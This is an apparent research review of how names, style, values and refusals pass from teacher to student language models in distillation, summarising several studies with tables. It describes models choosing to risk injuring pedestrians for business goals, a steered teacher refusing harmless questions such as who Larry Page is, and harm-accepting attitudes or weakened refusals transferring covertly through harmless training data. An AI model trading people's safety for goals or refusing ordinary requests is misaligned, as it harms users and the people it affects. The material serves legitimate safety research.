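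The task about the grumpy neighbour Mervin shows how this can go wrong. The system prompt told the model to brush off personal questions gruffly, and the user asked whether Mervin had a spare screw at his house. Both teachers handled this correctly, but Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens, never considered whether the question was personal, and broke the rule. Qwen's student reasoned for 408 tokens, went through the rules one at a time and followed them. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the point, but *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) offers broader support, finding that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than the much smaller QwQ-32B.

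The style a student copies may not be the teacher's natural one. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry solutions from Kimi K3. Before training, the student went back to reconsider a step in every solution. Afterwards it did so in 12.6 per cent of them, close to the 10.6 per cent in the training data. But the prompt had asked Kimi K3 for a concise solution under fixed headings and had shown it the recorded product of the reaction, so it had less reason to backtrack. Students in the imitation experiment also copied the style of the text they were trained on, picking up some of Claude's manner from Gemini.

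Many models have a switch that turns off the reasoning before an answer, but in on-policy distillation, where the student writes and the teacher scores, a student with reasoning switched off can still pick up habits from a teacher that reasons. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that teachers with reasoning switched on made such students' responses 2.72 to 5.82 times as long. Some students also began to emit a stray marker of the kind that closes a passage of reasoning. The habit brought some ability with it, as Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 13.8 points from a teacher that reasons and 3.6 points when it served as its own teacher. Reasoning at length helps with hard problems no matter who taught it, so a student can benefit from the habit without acquiring the teacher's skill.

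### What several teachers might leave behind

The experiments suggest that the parts of a persona have different sources. The name a student gives itself depends on which author's prose it learned to recognise in pre-training, and on how firmly post-training has fixed another name. Style comes from the text in the training set. Opinions seem to stay the same unless the training data cover them.

Suppose a developer trains a Qwen model on answers to everyday questions, 70 per cent of them written by Kimi-K3 and 30 per cent by Claude Sonnet 4. The student might call itself Claude, because pre-training probably linked Claude's prose to its name more strongly than it linked Kimi's prose to Kimi's name. It might also reason as briefly as Kimi-K3 and express Qwen's views on Taiwan. If it did all three consistently, it would appear stable on a test that scored each trait separately. But neither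 teacher has this combination of traits, so a user who was told "I'm Claude" would wrongly predict how long the student reasons and what it says about Taiwan.

In this example, the model gets its name from the minority teacher and its style from the majority teacher. The name is the easiest part to fix, since a developer can add examples that state the right one. That would remove the most visible sign of the mismatch but leave the other parts unchanged.

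None of the identity experiments combined data from several teachers. The closest evidence concerns only style and comes from Dream-7B, a released model whose training data included responses from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jang and colleagues found that its sentence structure moved closer to both teachers' during that training, and that traces of both remained in four later versions. Their measure averages over many responses, so it would give the same result whether each response mixed the two styles or different responses followed different teachers.

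The missing experiment could reuse most of the July set-up. A researcher would start with the base version of OLMo-3-32B, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both pass their names on to it. Both teachers would answer every prompt, and the researcher would pick one answer at random for the pool, so that the source couldn't be inferred from the prompt. Claude would supply 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the answers in each pool. Each pool would need several training seeds and a human-data control. Dong and colleagues' results are a reason to build pools of 100,000 answers as well as 1,000.

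Within each conversation, the student would have to write something on a neutral subject, take a position on a question that divides the two teachers, and say who made it. A question about Taiwan would not work, since both teachers hedge on it. If the student switches between whole teachers, its writing and positions should be more like Claude's in the conversations where it says Anthropic made it. If the parts pass on separately, the maker it names will not predict its writing or its positions. The pools with unequal shares would show whether the student identifies as the teacher that supplied more data or as the more recognisable one, whatever its share. The order of the tasks would also have to vary, because a student that has just called itself Claude may write more like Claude for the rest of the conversation.

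## Experiments on how values and refusals pass from teacher to student

In the July experiment on names, a student that had begun to call itself Claude kept its old opinions on China, a subject its training answers presumably never mentioned. But values can shift even when the training data don't mention them. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained students on answers to science questions and then measured how readily the students would risk injuring people to meet a business goal. Their willingness depended on which teacher had written the answers. Almost all the evidence on values and refusals comes from students trained on one teacher's answers. The exceptions are an experiment that pools answers from two versions of the same model and a method that sends harmful and harmless prompts to different teachers.

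### Attitudes to risk in science answers

Tang and Yen trained the open model Qwen3-32B to make two teachers with opposite attitudes to risk. They used 22 unfinished sentences about decisions at work, each with two endings. In one, where a change had a two per cent chance of injuring someone, the harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change back until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to go ahead. During training, they pushed the network's activations towards the opposite ending, so that each teacher had to learn its own ending firmly enough to withstand the push. The unmodified Qwen3-32B served as a third teacher.

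The teachers then answered questions in science, mathematics and engineering. Tang and Yen kept about 6,900 questions that every version of the model had answered correctly. The three resulting training sets had the same questions, only correct answers, and no harmful requests or refusals. On each set, they trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B (an older model from the same family), Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

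The main test, ManagerBench, puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between the operation's goal and people's safety. In one scenario, the model runs a delivery fleet and can halve delivery times by accepting a 5 per cent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table shows how often each student chose to avoid harm.

| Student | Before training | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
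|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The two altered teachers scored 24.9 and 56.3 per cent, a gap of 31 points, and their students' scores were 15 to 28 points apart. Ministral and Granite do not share a starting model with the teacher, so this transfer is not subliminal learning as Cloud and colleagues described it.

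None of the three students became clearly more reckless after learning from the harm-accepting teacher. Ministral and Granite avoided harm more often than before, and Qwen2.5-7B avoided it less often, but not by a statistically significant amount. The teacher's influence is visible only when its students are compared with students of the other teachers, so a developer who compared each student only with its earlier self would have missed it.

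The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Tang and Yen retrained two of the students with new random seeds, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 27.7 points in the first run to 18.7 and 23.2 in the two new runs. For Granite it fell from 23.5 to 18.6 and 16.7. Part of the shift is general caution, since the choice of teacher also made a difference when only property was at risk. In those scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B put the goal first 95 per cent of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 85 per cent of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding one.

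Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These teachers were 27 points apart, nearly as far apart as the Qwen pair, but their students differed much less, by 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite. Ministral comes from the same company as these teachers, so a common developer does not guarantee strong transfer. They did not isolate the cause of the weaker effect.

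The teachers' attitudes had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. The two Qwen teachers complied with such requests at almost the same rate (5.5 and 5.0 per cent on HarmBench, a standard test), so their students had little difference to copy. The result therefore cannot show whether refusals pass from teacher to student. It does suggest that an attitude to risk in business decisions can change without changing refusals, which is a reason to test the two separately.

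### Pooling two attitudes to risk

Tang and Yen also pooled answers from the harm-accepting teacher and the unmodified Qwen3-32B, with only one of the two answering each question. The table compares the students' harm-avoidance rates with the rates they would have if each teacher's influence were proportional to its share of the answers.

| Share from the unmodified teacher | Qwen2.5-7B | If proportional | Granite-4.1-8B | If proportional |
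|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| 25% | 39.3% | 34.6% | 35.3% | 32.2% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 75% | 49.2% | 41.9% | 46.5% | 40.5% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% | 44.7% |

Even when the harm-accepting teacher supplied three quarters of the answers and the unmodified teacher the rest, both students avoided harm significantly more often than students of the harm-accepting teacher alone. All six mixtures were above the proportional rate, which might mean that the unmodified teacher had more influence than its share of the data. However, Tang and Yen trained each mixture only once, and retraining alone could move a student's rate by as much as 9 points. Noise is also the most likely reason both students scored higher with 75 per cent of the answers from the unmodified teacher than with 100 per cent.

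The researchers turned off random sampling, so the students could not switch personas at random from one response to the next. Either a blended or a context-dependent persona could still produce these intermediate rates.

In a related experiment, Tang and Yen moved the weights of the harm-avoiding teacher's student step by step towards those of the harm-accepting teacher's student, and the model made harmful choices steadily more often. A random change of the same size had no comparable effect. This result fits the account in which traits add up as directions inside the network, but it leaves the same two possibilities open.

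### Where the teachers' answers diverge

To find out which parts of a science answer carry an attitude to risk, Tang and Yen looked for *divergence tokens*. At every position in a response, they gave both altered teachers the text so far and noted each one's most likely next token. A token counts as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the response predicts it and the other teacher predicts a different one.

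About 2 per cent of positions met this definition. The most common divergence tokens were everyday words, punctuation and formatting marks, and none related to harm. For example, the word "how" was a divergence token in 35 per cent of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

The researchers then retrained two students with these positions left out of the training loss. The gap between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers shrank by 59 per cent for Granite, from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and by 29 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions gave gaps of 26.1 points for Granite and 27.1 for Qwen. The Granite result is convincing because the gap fell well below 16.7 points, the smallest in any of its ordinary runs. The Qwen result is weaker because one ordinary run with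 a different seed gave an even smaller gap, 18.7 points.

Some of the signal may come from how Tang and Yen built their teachers. Words that distinguish the two teachers especially often, such as "spread", "round" and "hold", also occur in the sentence endings the teachers were trained on. Teachers that acquired their values through ordinary post-training might produce a different or weaker signal.

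Paraphrasing did not remove the effect. Before any training, each of the three student models rewrote the Qwen teachers' answers, and new students learned from the rewrites. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. When Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting, about two thirds of the words at divergence positions were again divergence tokens in the new text.

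The model that rewrote the teacher's answers also influenced the student. After training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B ended 10 points below its original harm-avoidance rate when Ministral had rewritten them and 11 points above it when Granite had. A developer who has one model polish the others' responses may therefore be adding that model's values to the training data.

### On-policy scoring and later safety training

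A teacher can pass on its attitude to risk without writing any of the training text. In an on-policy version of the experiment, a Qwen teacher only scored the students' own answers to the science questions. Over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4 per cent of scenarios after training with scores from the harm-accepting teacher and in 35.8 per cent after training with scores from the harm-avoiding teacher. For Granite, the figures were 33.4 and 42.5 per cent.

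These gaps of 7 and 9 points are less than half the average gaps from fine-tuning. The teacher has fewer chances to introduce something new when the student writes its own text, but the on-policy training also used a learning rate ten times lower, so the comparison is not fair. For Qwen2.5-7B, the whole gap came from the harm-accepting teacher, because the harm-avoiding teacher's scores had almost the same effect as the unmodified teacher's.

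Granite and Qwen split text into different tokens, which normally rules out token-by-token scoring. Tang and Yen instead compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the shortest stretches of text that start and end at a token boundary in both. On-policy distillation can therefore combine teachers from different companies, and the student may pick up their values.

Later safety training reduced the teacher's influence but did not remove it. Tang and Yen took students of the unmodified and harm-accepting teachers and trained them further with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. The pairs came from a general safety dataset. Harm avoidance rose in every student:

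| Student | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% → 52.1% | 31.0% → 39.3% | 14.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 44.7% → 72.5% | 28.1% → 65.5% | 16.6 points | 7.0 points |

Preference pairs written to resemble the ManagerBench scenarios did no better at closing the gap. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 responses from the general safety dataset reduced harm avoidance to below 8 per cent in all four students and steeply increased compliance with harmful requests.

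### Refusals that weaken on harmless data

Refusals can also change through data that contain none. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a model's refusals to varying degrees by steering its activations. Each weakened teacher answered harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The researchers then measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests and calculated a transfer ratio:

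τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − unaltered teacher's rate)

A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's change passed on, and a ratio of 1 means all of it did. Before any weakening, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 1 per cent of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 4 per cent.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | τ | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | τ |
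|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama student hardly changed until its teacher answered nearly every harmful request, whereas the Qwen student changed with its teacher from the start. No single ratio therefore describes how much of a trait passes from teacher to student, even for one model and one trait. The estimates are rough because each rests on 100 requests, and 19 per cent of the Llama teacher's test responses at the strongest setting were garbled. König and colleagues did not steer a teacher in a random direction for comparison, so steering in any direction may have caused some of the damage.

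By the same measure, the average gaps in Tang and Yen's three runs give ratios of about 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.62 for Granite, even though their students and teachers were different models. The comparison is loose because Tang and Yen used about seven times as many examples and tested a different behaviour. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that a developer can avoid inherited values simply by choosing teachers from other model families.

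König and colleagues' control student matters because refusals can weaken even when nothing is wrong with the teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small students to match both the human-written answers in a harmless dataset and the probabilities of a larger, unaltered teacher. One student, Gemma-2-2B, complied with 16.0 per cent of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, before this training and 51.4 per cent afterwards. But training on the human-written answers alone raised its rate to 53.2 per cent, so the teacher was probably not the cause.

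The teacher may have contributed in other cases. On HarmBench, a Llama student's rate rose from 12.2 per cent to 22.5 per cent after training on the human-written answers alone, and to 39.8 per cent when training included the teacher's probabilities. All these figures come from training in a chat format, with markers showing whose turn it is. Without the markers, distillation raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench only to 19.2 per cent.

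### Refusals taught directly

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tested whether training on a cautious teacher's refusals makes a student safer. Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1 per cent of their test prompts. They fine-tuned three students on its responses to about 28,000 safety prompts in ten languages. The test used 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data.

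| Student | Unsafe answers before | After all of o1-mini's responses | After its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students gave more unsafe answers after training on the full set, although the small rise for Llama did not replicate across repeated runs. The students also got worse at school mathematics.

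Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage partly to how o1-mini refuses. Another model classed 57 per cent of the responses as simple refusals and 33 per cent as "boundary" responses, which carefully discuss a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start and roughly halved Gemma's unsafe answers.

This is good evidence that the content of the refusals mattered, but the reason is unclear. The dataset of simple refusals was also smaller, and the researchers did not compare it with a random selection of the same size. In the experiment by Budathoki and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B lost over 40 per cent of its refusals on SORRY-Bench after training on harmless human-written answers, so its large rise here may be due more to Gemma than to o1-mini.

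Zhang and colleagues used only one teacher, but a pool of teachers can easily contain the same mixture of responses. One teacher might refuse a question about explosives in one sentence, while another explains the history of mining and leaves out the recipe. Neither response is unsafe, but if boundary responses do weaken refusals, a student trained on both teachers could end up less safe than one trained only on the blunter teacher.

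### Sending harmful prompts to a safety teacher

When one teacher refuses and another complies, a developer can decide in advance which one handles each prompt, as some already do for mathematics and code. Guo, Ma and colleagues used this approach in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) to repair models that had lost their refusals. They first fine-tuned a model on a useful task, such as writing database queries, together with harmful answers. The damaged model could do the task but also answered about 60 per cent of harmful requests.

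The original model then became the *safety teacher* and the damaged model became the *task teacher*. The student started as a copy of the damaged model. Each training example carried a label for the dataset it came from, and the label chose the teacher whose next-token probabilities q the student had to match:

- q(v) = p_safety(v | text so far) for examples from the harmful set
- q(v) = p_task(v | text so far) for examples from the task set

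In the mixture formula, this gives the safety teacher a weight of 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on all others, so no prompt has two conflicting targets. The loss at each token compares q with the student's probabilities p:

loss = Σ_v q(v) · log [q(v) / p(v)] + q_rest · log (q_rest / p_rest)

The sum covers the K tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probability (K is 50 in the researchers' comparison of teachers), and "rest" is the combined probability of all other tokens. Despite the paper's title, the published algorithm has no step in which the student generates a response, so it isn't on-policy distillation in the usual sense.

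The table gives results for database queries when the researchers used each model's usual chat format throughout.

| Model | Task accuracy, damaged → repaired | Harmful requests answered, damaged → repaired | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.1% → 62.6% | 62.1% → 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 69.6% | 61.6% → 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% → 68.9% | 63.3% → 5.3% | 2.4% |

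Each student refused about as often as its safety teacher and did the task about as well as its task teacher. To separate the teachers' contributions, Guo and colleagues repeated the repair of a Llama-2 model with different teachers. Without the task teacher, the student answered 1.9 per cent of harmful requests, down from 2.4, but its accuracy fell from 61.7 to 53.6 per cent. With a task teacher that had never seen harmful answers, accuracy rose to 66.7 per cent and the harmful rate stayed at 2.4. The damaged task teacher therefore did not visibly weaken the student's refusals, even though König and colleagues found that weakened refusals can pass through harmless data. Direct training on the safety teacher's refusals apparently outweighed any such effect.

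The student also seems to have inherited its safety teacher's weaknesses. When harmful prompts were given as bare text, without the usual chat markers, the repaired Llama-2 answered 19.7 per cent of them and the original Llama-2 answered 18.6 per cent. The student was therefore about as safe as its teacher both with and without the markers. Guo and colleagues found that harmful answers rebounded without the markers under every repair method they tested.

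### A safety teacher that refuses everything

A strict safety teacher could also make a student refuse harmless requests. Guo and colleagues did not measure this directly, but Li, An and colleagues (2026) did in *SafeSteer*. They made a teacher by steering a model's activations towards refusal so strongly that it turned down nearly every request. One of their teachers refused to say who Larry Page is, explaining that it could not help with illegal activities.

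The student was an unsteered copy of the same model, and it saw only 100 prompts, all harmful. This was true on-policy distillation, but Li and colleagues restricted the teacher's scoring to a set S of 50 tokens that the steering made much more likely in refusals:

loss = Σ_{v in S} p_student(v) · log [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

They then counted refusals of 805 harmless requests. The last column gives the average share of harmful requests answered across seven safety tests.

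| Model | Harmless requests refused by the teacher | Harmless requests refused, before → after | Harmful requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% | 2.2% → 4.0% | 2.9% → 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 1.4% → 2.7% | 4.6% → 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 2.1% → 2.2% | 5.3% → 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 1.6% → 1.2% | 3.8% → 3.5% |

None of the students came close to copying the teacher's refusals of harmless requests. The two Qwen students refused about twice as many as before, though the numbers are small (from 18 to 32 and from 11 to 22). The Llama students, trained with a learning rate ten times lower, barely changed on harmless requests but also became only slightly safer. They may have avoided the teacher's excessive refusals because they learned less from the teacher overall.

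It is unclear whether the choice of prompts or the restriction to 50 tokens produced this result. Li and colleagues also trained students without the restriction, but they compared those students on mathematics and code, not on refusals. The choice of prompts is a plausible explanation because all four models could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and Clarke and colleagues' experiment with user names suggests that students more easily learn to link a trait to a cue they already associate with it.

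### Conflicts that routing leaves open

Routing works when someone can say which teacher should answer a prompt. Guo and colleagues tested it on harmful requests and on tasks such as database queries and dialogue summaries, two kinds of prompt that are easy to tell apart. Most of the harmless requests in Li and colleagues' test were ordinary. Neither study covers a prompt like the locked-out user's question about picking a lock.

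Suppose a classifier estimates a 40 per cent chance that this question is harmful. The safety teacher would refuse it nine times in ten and the task teacher one time in ten. If the developer sends everything below 50 per cent to the task teacher, the student learns to refuse one time in ten. If a rewording raised the estimate to 60 per cent, the question would go to the safety teacher and the student would learn to refuse nine times in ten. Weighting the teachers by the estimate avoids this jump but brings back the conflict between them. Pooled fine-tuning would then produce a student that refuses 42 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), switching between refusing and answering from one response to the next. The base-relative consensus rule of Narang and colleagues would avoid the switching only if the starting model already had a settled policy on such questions.

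Teachers can also refuse the same request for different reasons. One may decline to explain lock picking because burglary is illegal, and another because it cannot verify who owns the house. Their refusal rates match, so a router would have no basis for choosing between them, but they would answer differently if the user offered proof of ownership. Li and colleagues' method depends on the vocabulary of the reasons, since words such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful" rank high among the 50 tokens. It cannot distinguish good reasons from bad ones when both use the same vocabulary, as the teacher that would not identify Larry Page did.

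Many differences in values never involve a harmful request. If a user shares a weak business plan, one teacher may point out its flaws while another encourages the user to go ahead. Safety labels would not show which response is right, so both would go into the task data and the conflict would remain. Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher would also qualify as a task teacher, because it refused harmful requests about as often as the original model and answered the science questions correctly. The student could then regain its refusals from the safety teacher and still learn from the task teacher to accept injuries in exchange for faster deliveries.

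## How developers combine teachers in practice

Guo and colleagues used a label on each prompt to choose between a safety teacher and a task teacher. Large developers use the same kind of routing for mathematics, code and other skills, often with many more teachers. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) count more than ten for DeepSeek-V4 and nine for Kimi K3 in *Open-MOPD*. These students learn from several teachers at once, unlike most of the students in earlier experiments. But their developers test little besides skill at tasks, so almost everything about their personas is inferred from how the training works.

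### Specialists with a common origin

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes multi-teacher on-policy distillation for a model with 309 billion parameters. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, later compared the method with alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples from every subject.
2. Train several copies of this model with reinforcement learning, each on its own subject. These specialists become the teachers. Xiaomi's subjects include mathematics, coding, web search, tool use and safety.
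3. Train another copy, the student, on prompts from all the subjects. The student answers each prompt, and the specialist for that subject scores every token of the answer.

For each token y in the student's answer, Xiaomi's score is

score = log p_teacher(y) − log p_student(y) + α · outcome

The first two terms are the usual token score of on-policy distillation. The third term rewards the whole answer, for example when a program passes its tests, and α sets the weight of that reward. Ma and colleagues limit the token score to between −5 and 5. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the score is about −7.6, and the limit raises it to −5.

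Ma and colleagues compared methods on a scale where the starting student scores 0 and the specialists score 1. Multi-teacher distillation scored 0.937 across mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once scored 0.882, pooled fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers 0.824, and a plain average of the specialists' weights 0.328. Pooled fine-tuning slightly exceeded the specialist on instruction following but closed only 65 per cent of the gap between student and specialist on software engineering, while distillation closed 91 to 95 per cent in every subject.

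Xiaomi's results for the full-sized model are similar, with some exceptions:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
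| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

Creative writing is the closest thing to a test of style in this list. The best available teacher for it was the student's own earlier version, so the token scores on those prompts should have kept the student's writing about the same, but its score fell by 3.9 points. Training on the other subjects may have affected its writing, though the outcome rewards or noise could also explain a drop of this size.

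Xiaomi trained its safety specialist with another model judging the answers against written criteria. But Xiaomi's evaluation doesn't measure refusals, values or self-identification, so we can't tell whether the final model refuses as its safety specialist does, or whether learning from the coding and search specialists weakened those refusals.

### What happens with an outside teacher

Ma and colleagues also replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics but does not descend from the student's starting model. They kept the other two specialists the same. On the AIME 2026 mathematics test, the student scored 54.5 per cent before distillation, 65.3 per cent after learning from the original specialist, and 51.6 per cent after learning from the larger teacher. When they trained with the larger teacher using a second method, which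 compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position instead of only the token the student wrote, the student scored 0.4 per cent.

The researchers attribute this to the distance between student and teacher. At the start of training, the average KL divergence per token was about 0.19 for the outside teacher and 0.04 for the specialist. Song and Zheng describe one way distance can hurt: a negative score discourages a token without identifying a better one, and an alternative that the student almost never writes gets little direct encouragement. That cannot be the full explanation here, because the version that shows the student the teacher's alternatives failed much worse.

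A common origin helps, but other experiments show that it isn't necessary. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught medicine to Qwen3-4B with a teacher built on Qwen3-8B. With that teacher alone, the student's average on medical tests rose from 41.0 to 47.9 per cent. Ma and colleagues tried only one outside teacher, which differed from the specialist in both size and origin, so either difference could have caused the failure.

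In the failed runs, the student whose mathematics score had collapsed to 0.4 per cent still scored 51.2 per cent on software repair, slightly more than the student with three proper specialists. Its instruction following fell by only a few points. Routing can therefore make a student behave very differently on different subjects, which a context-dependent persona would require.

In ordinary use of the method, the teachers' personas probably differ much less than this. All the specialists start with the name, style and refusals they learned in the first stage, and rewarding correct proofs is unlikely to change a model's name. Most of the student's persona should therefore come from the first stage, which may itself use text from several models. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, that stage used instruction-following examples from gpt-oss-120b and software examples from other open models. Reinforcement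 learning may still change the specialists' styles. The specialists also share the student's starting model, which is the usual condition for subliminal learning.

### How often specialists conflict

Even when specialists share a starting model, a single student taught by all of them can improve less than separate students taught by one each. Gao and colleagues trained mathematics, code and instruction-following specialists from the same fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, which averaged 25.7 per cent on six tests. Three separate students, one per specialist, averaged 31.6 per cent, but a single student taught by all three averaged 28.1 per cent.

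To find out whether conflict between the teachers was responsible, Gao and colleagues had all three score the same tokens in the student's answers. They measured disagreement as

c = max log p_teacher(y) − min log p_teacher(y)

where the maximum and minimum are over the three teachers. The average was 0.126, which means that the teacher most favourable to a token gave it about 13 per cent more probability than the least favourable one did. Only 0.62 per cent of tokens had a disagreement above 1, where the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than 2.7. The share was 3.9 per cent for instruction following and 0.31 per cent for mathematics.

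The researchers then removed the most disputed 1, 5 or 20 per cent of tokens from the training loss, and the student's average fell by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points respectively. In another run, they replaced the subject's own teacher with the average of all three teachers' log-probabilities wherever the disagreement was 1 or less. This is the geometric mean from the theory of on-policy distillation, and with it the student's average fell by 0.83 points. The drop probably occurred because averaging weakens what a single specialist has learned. If training raised the log-probability of a certain step only in the mathematics specialist, averaging the three teachers leaves a third of the increase.

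Even rare disagreements could matter a great deal. In a single-teacher experiment in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) rewarded only the tokens to which the teacher gave much more probability than the student did. These were fewer than 1.5 per cent of all tokens, yet the student averaged 64.5 per cent on mathematics, compared with 64.1 per cent after ordinary distillation on every token. Disagreements on 0.62 per cent of tokens could therefore have a large effect, so Gao and colleagues' removal test is better evidence than their count.

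This matters even more for persona, because the opening of a reply can determine how the rest goes. Two teachers with opposite refusal policies could disagree about the first word but, once that word is chosen, agree on nearly every later one.

### Blocking updates that another teacher opposes

Lin and colleagues also changed the training of a student with a mathematics teacher and a code teacher. Each token gets a score of +1, −1 or 0 instead of a graded one:

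- If both teachers give the token more probability than the student does, it gets +1. If both give it less, it gets −1.
- If the teachers point in opposite directions, the token follows the subject's own teacher, unless the other teacher's log-probability differs from the student's by a set threshold or more in the opposite direction. In that case it gets 0.

With a threshold of 0.8 (a factor of about 2.2 in probability), the student scored 32.9 per cent on the LiveCodeBench programming test, compared with 27.9 per cent under ordinary routing. Most other scores rose by two points or less. With a threshold of 0, every token on which the teachers pointed in opposite directions got a score of 0. The share of such tokens eventually passed 90 per cent, and the student did no better than under ordinary routing.

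That figure is so far from 0.62 per cent because the two teams count different things. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.50, the mathematics teacher 0.52 and the code teacher 0.49. One teacher would raise the student's probability and the other would lower it, so Lin and colleagues count a conflict. By Gao and colleagues' measure, the disagreement is 0.06, far below their limit. As a student gets closer to its teachers, more of its probabilities will lie between theirs, which would explain why the share keeps rising.

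The teams disagree about how to handle conflicts between teachers. Removing disputed tokens lowered scores for Gao and colleagues, while blocking strongly opposed updates seemed to help for Lin and colleagues. The rules differ, since a specialist can be far from the other teachers without any of them opposing its update. Lin and colleagues also changed from graded scores to +1 and −1, and they report no multi-teacher run that used the new scores without blocking. Their results at two thresholds show that blocking too much is harmful, but not that blocking strong conflicts produced the gain.

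### A medical teacher that does not fit

Tian and colleagues found a larger problem when they added medicine to mathematics and code. The medical teacher alone raised Qwen3-4B's medical score from 41.0 to 47.9 per cent. When the student also learned from a mathematics teacher, the score was 39.5 per cent, lower than before training. It was 40.8 with a code teacher added instead, and 41.0 with both teachers added. Mathematics and code combined without loss.

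Their remedy lets the other teachers influence how strongly the student learns from its assigned one. For each token, they compare both teachers with a frozen copy of the starting student:

s = tanh(d_own / τ) · tanh(d_other / τ)

Here d is a teacher's log-probability minus the frozen student's, and τ sets how quickly a difference counts as strong. If both teachers have moved in the same direction, s is positive and the token counts for more, but it counts for less if they have moved in opposite directions. A second step removes part of any gradient update that would take the student further from the other teacher on the same answer. With all three teachers, the medical score rose to 48.5 per cent, and mathematics and code scores were slightly higher than under ordinary routing.

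Tian and colleagues also checked whether disagreement between teachers predicts conflicting updates. They sorted batches of answers into five groups by disagreement and counted how often the two teachers' gradients pointed in opposing directions. The share rose from 24 per cent in the group with the least disagreement to 40 per cent in the group with the most for mathematics, and from 46 to 76 per cent for medicine.

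| Study | Definition of a conflict | How common | Effect of changing those updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Teachers' probabilities for a token differ by a factor above 2.7 | 0.62% of tokens | Removing the most disputed tokens lowers scores |
| Lin and colleagues | One teacher is above the student and the other below | Eventually over 90% of tokens | Blocking all conflicts gives no gain; most scores rise when only strong ones are blocked |
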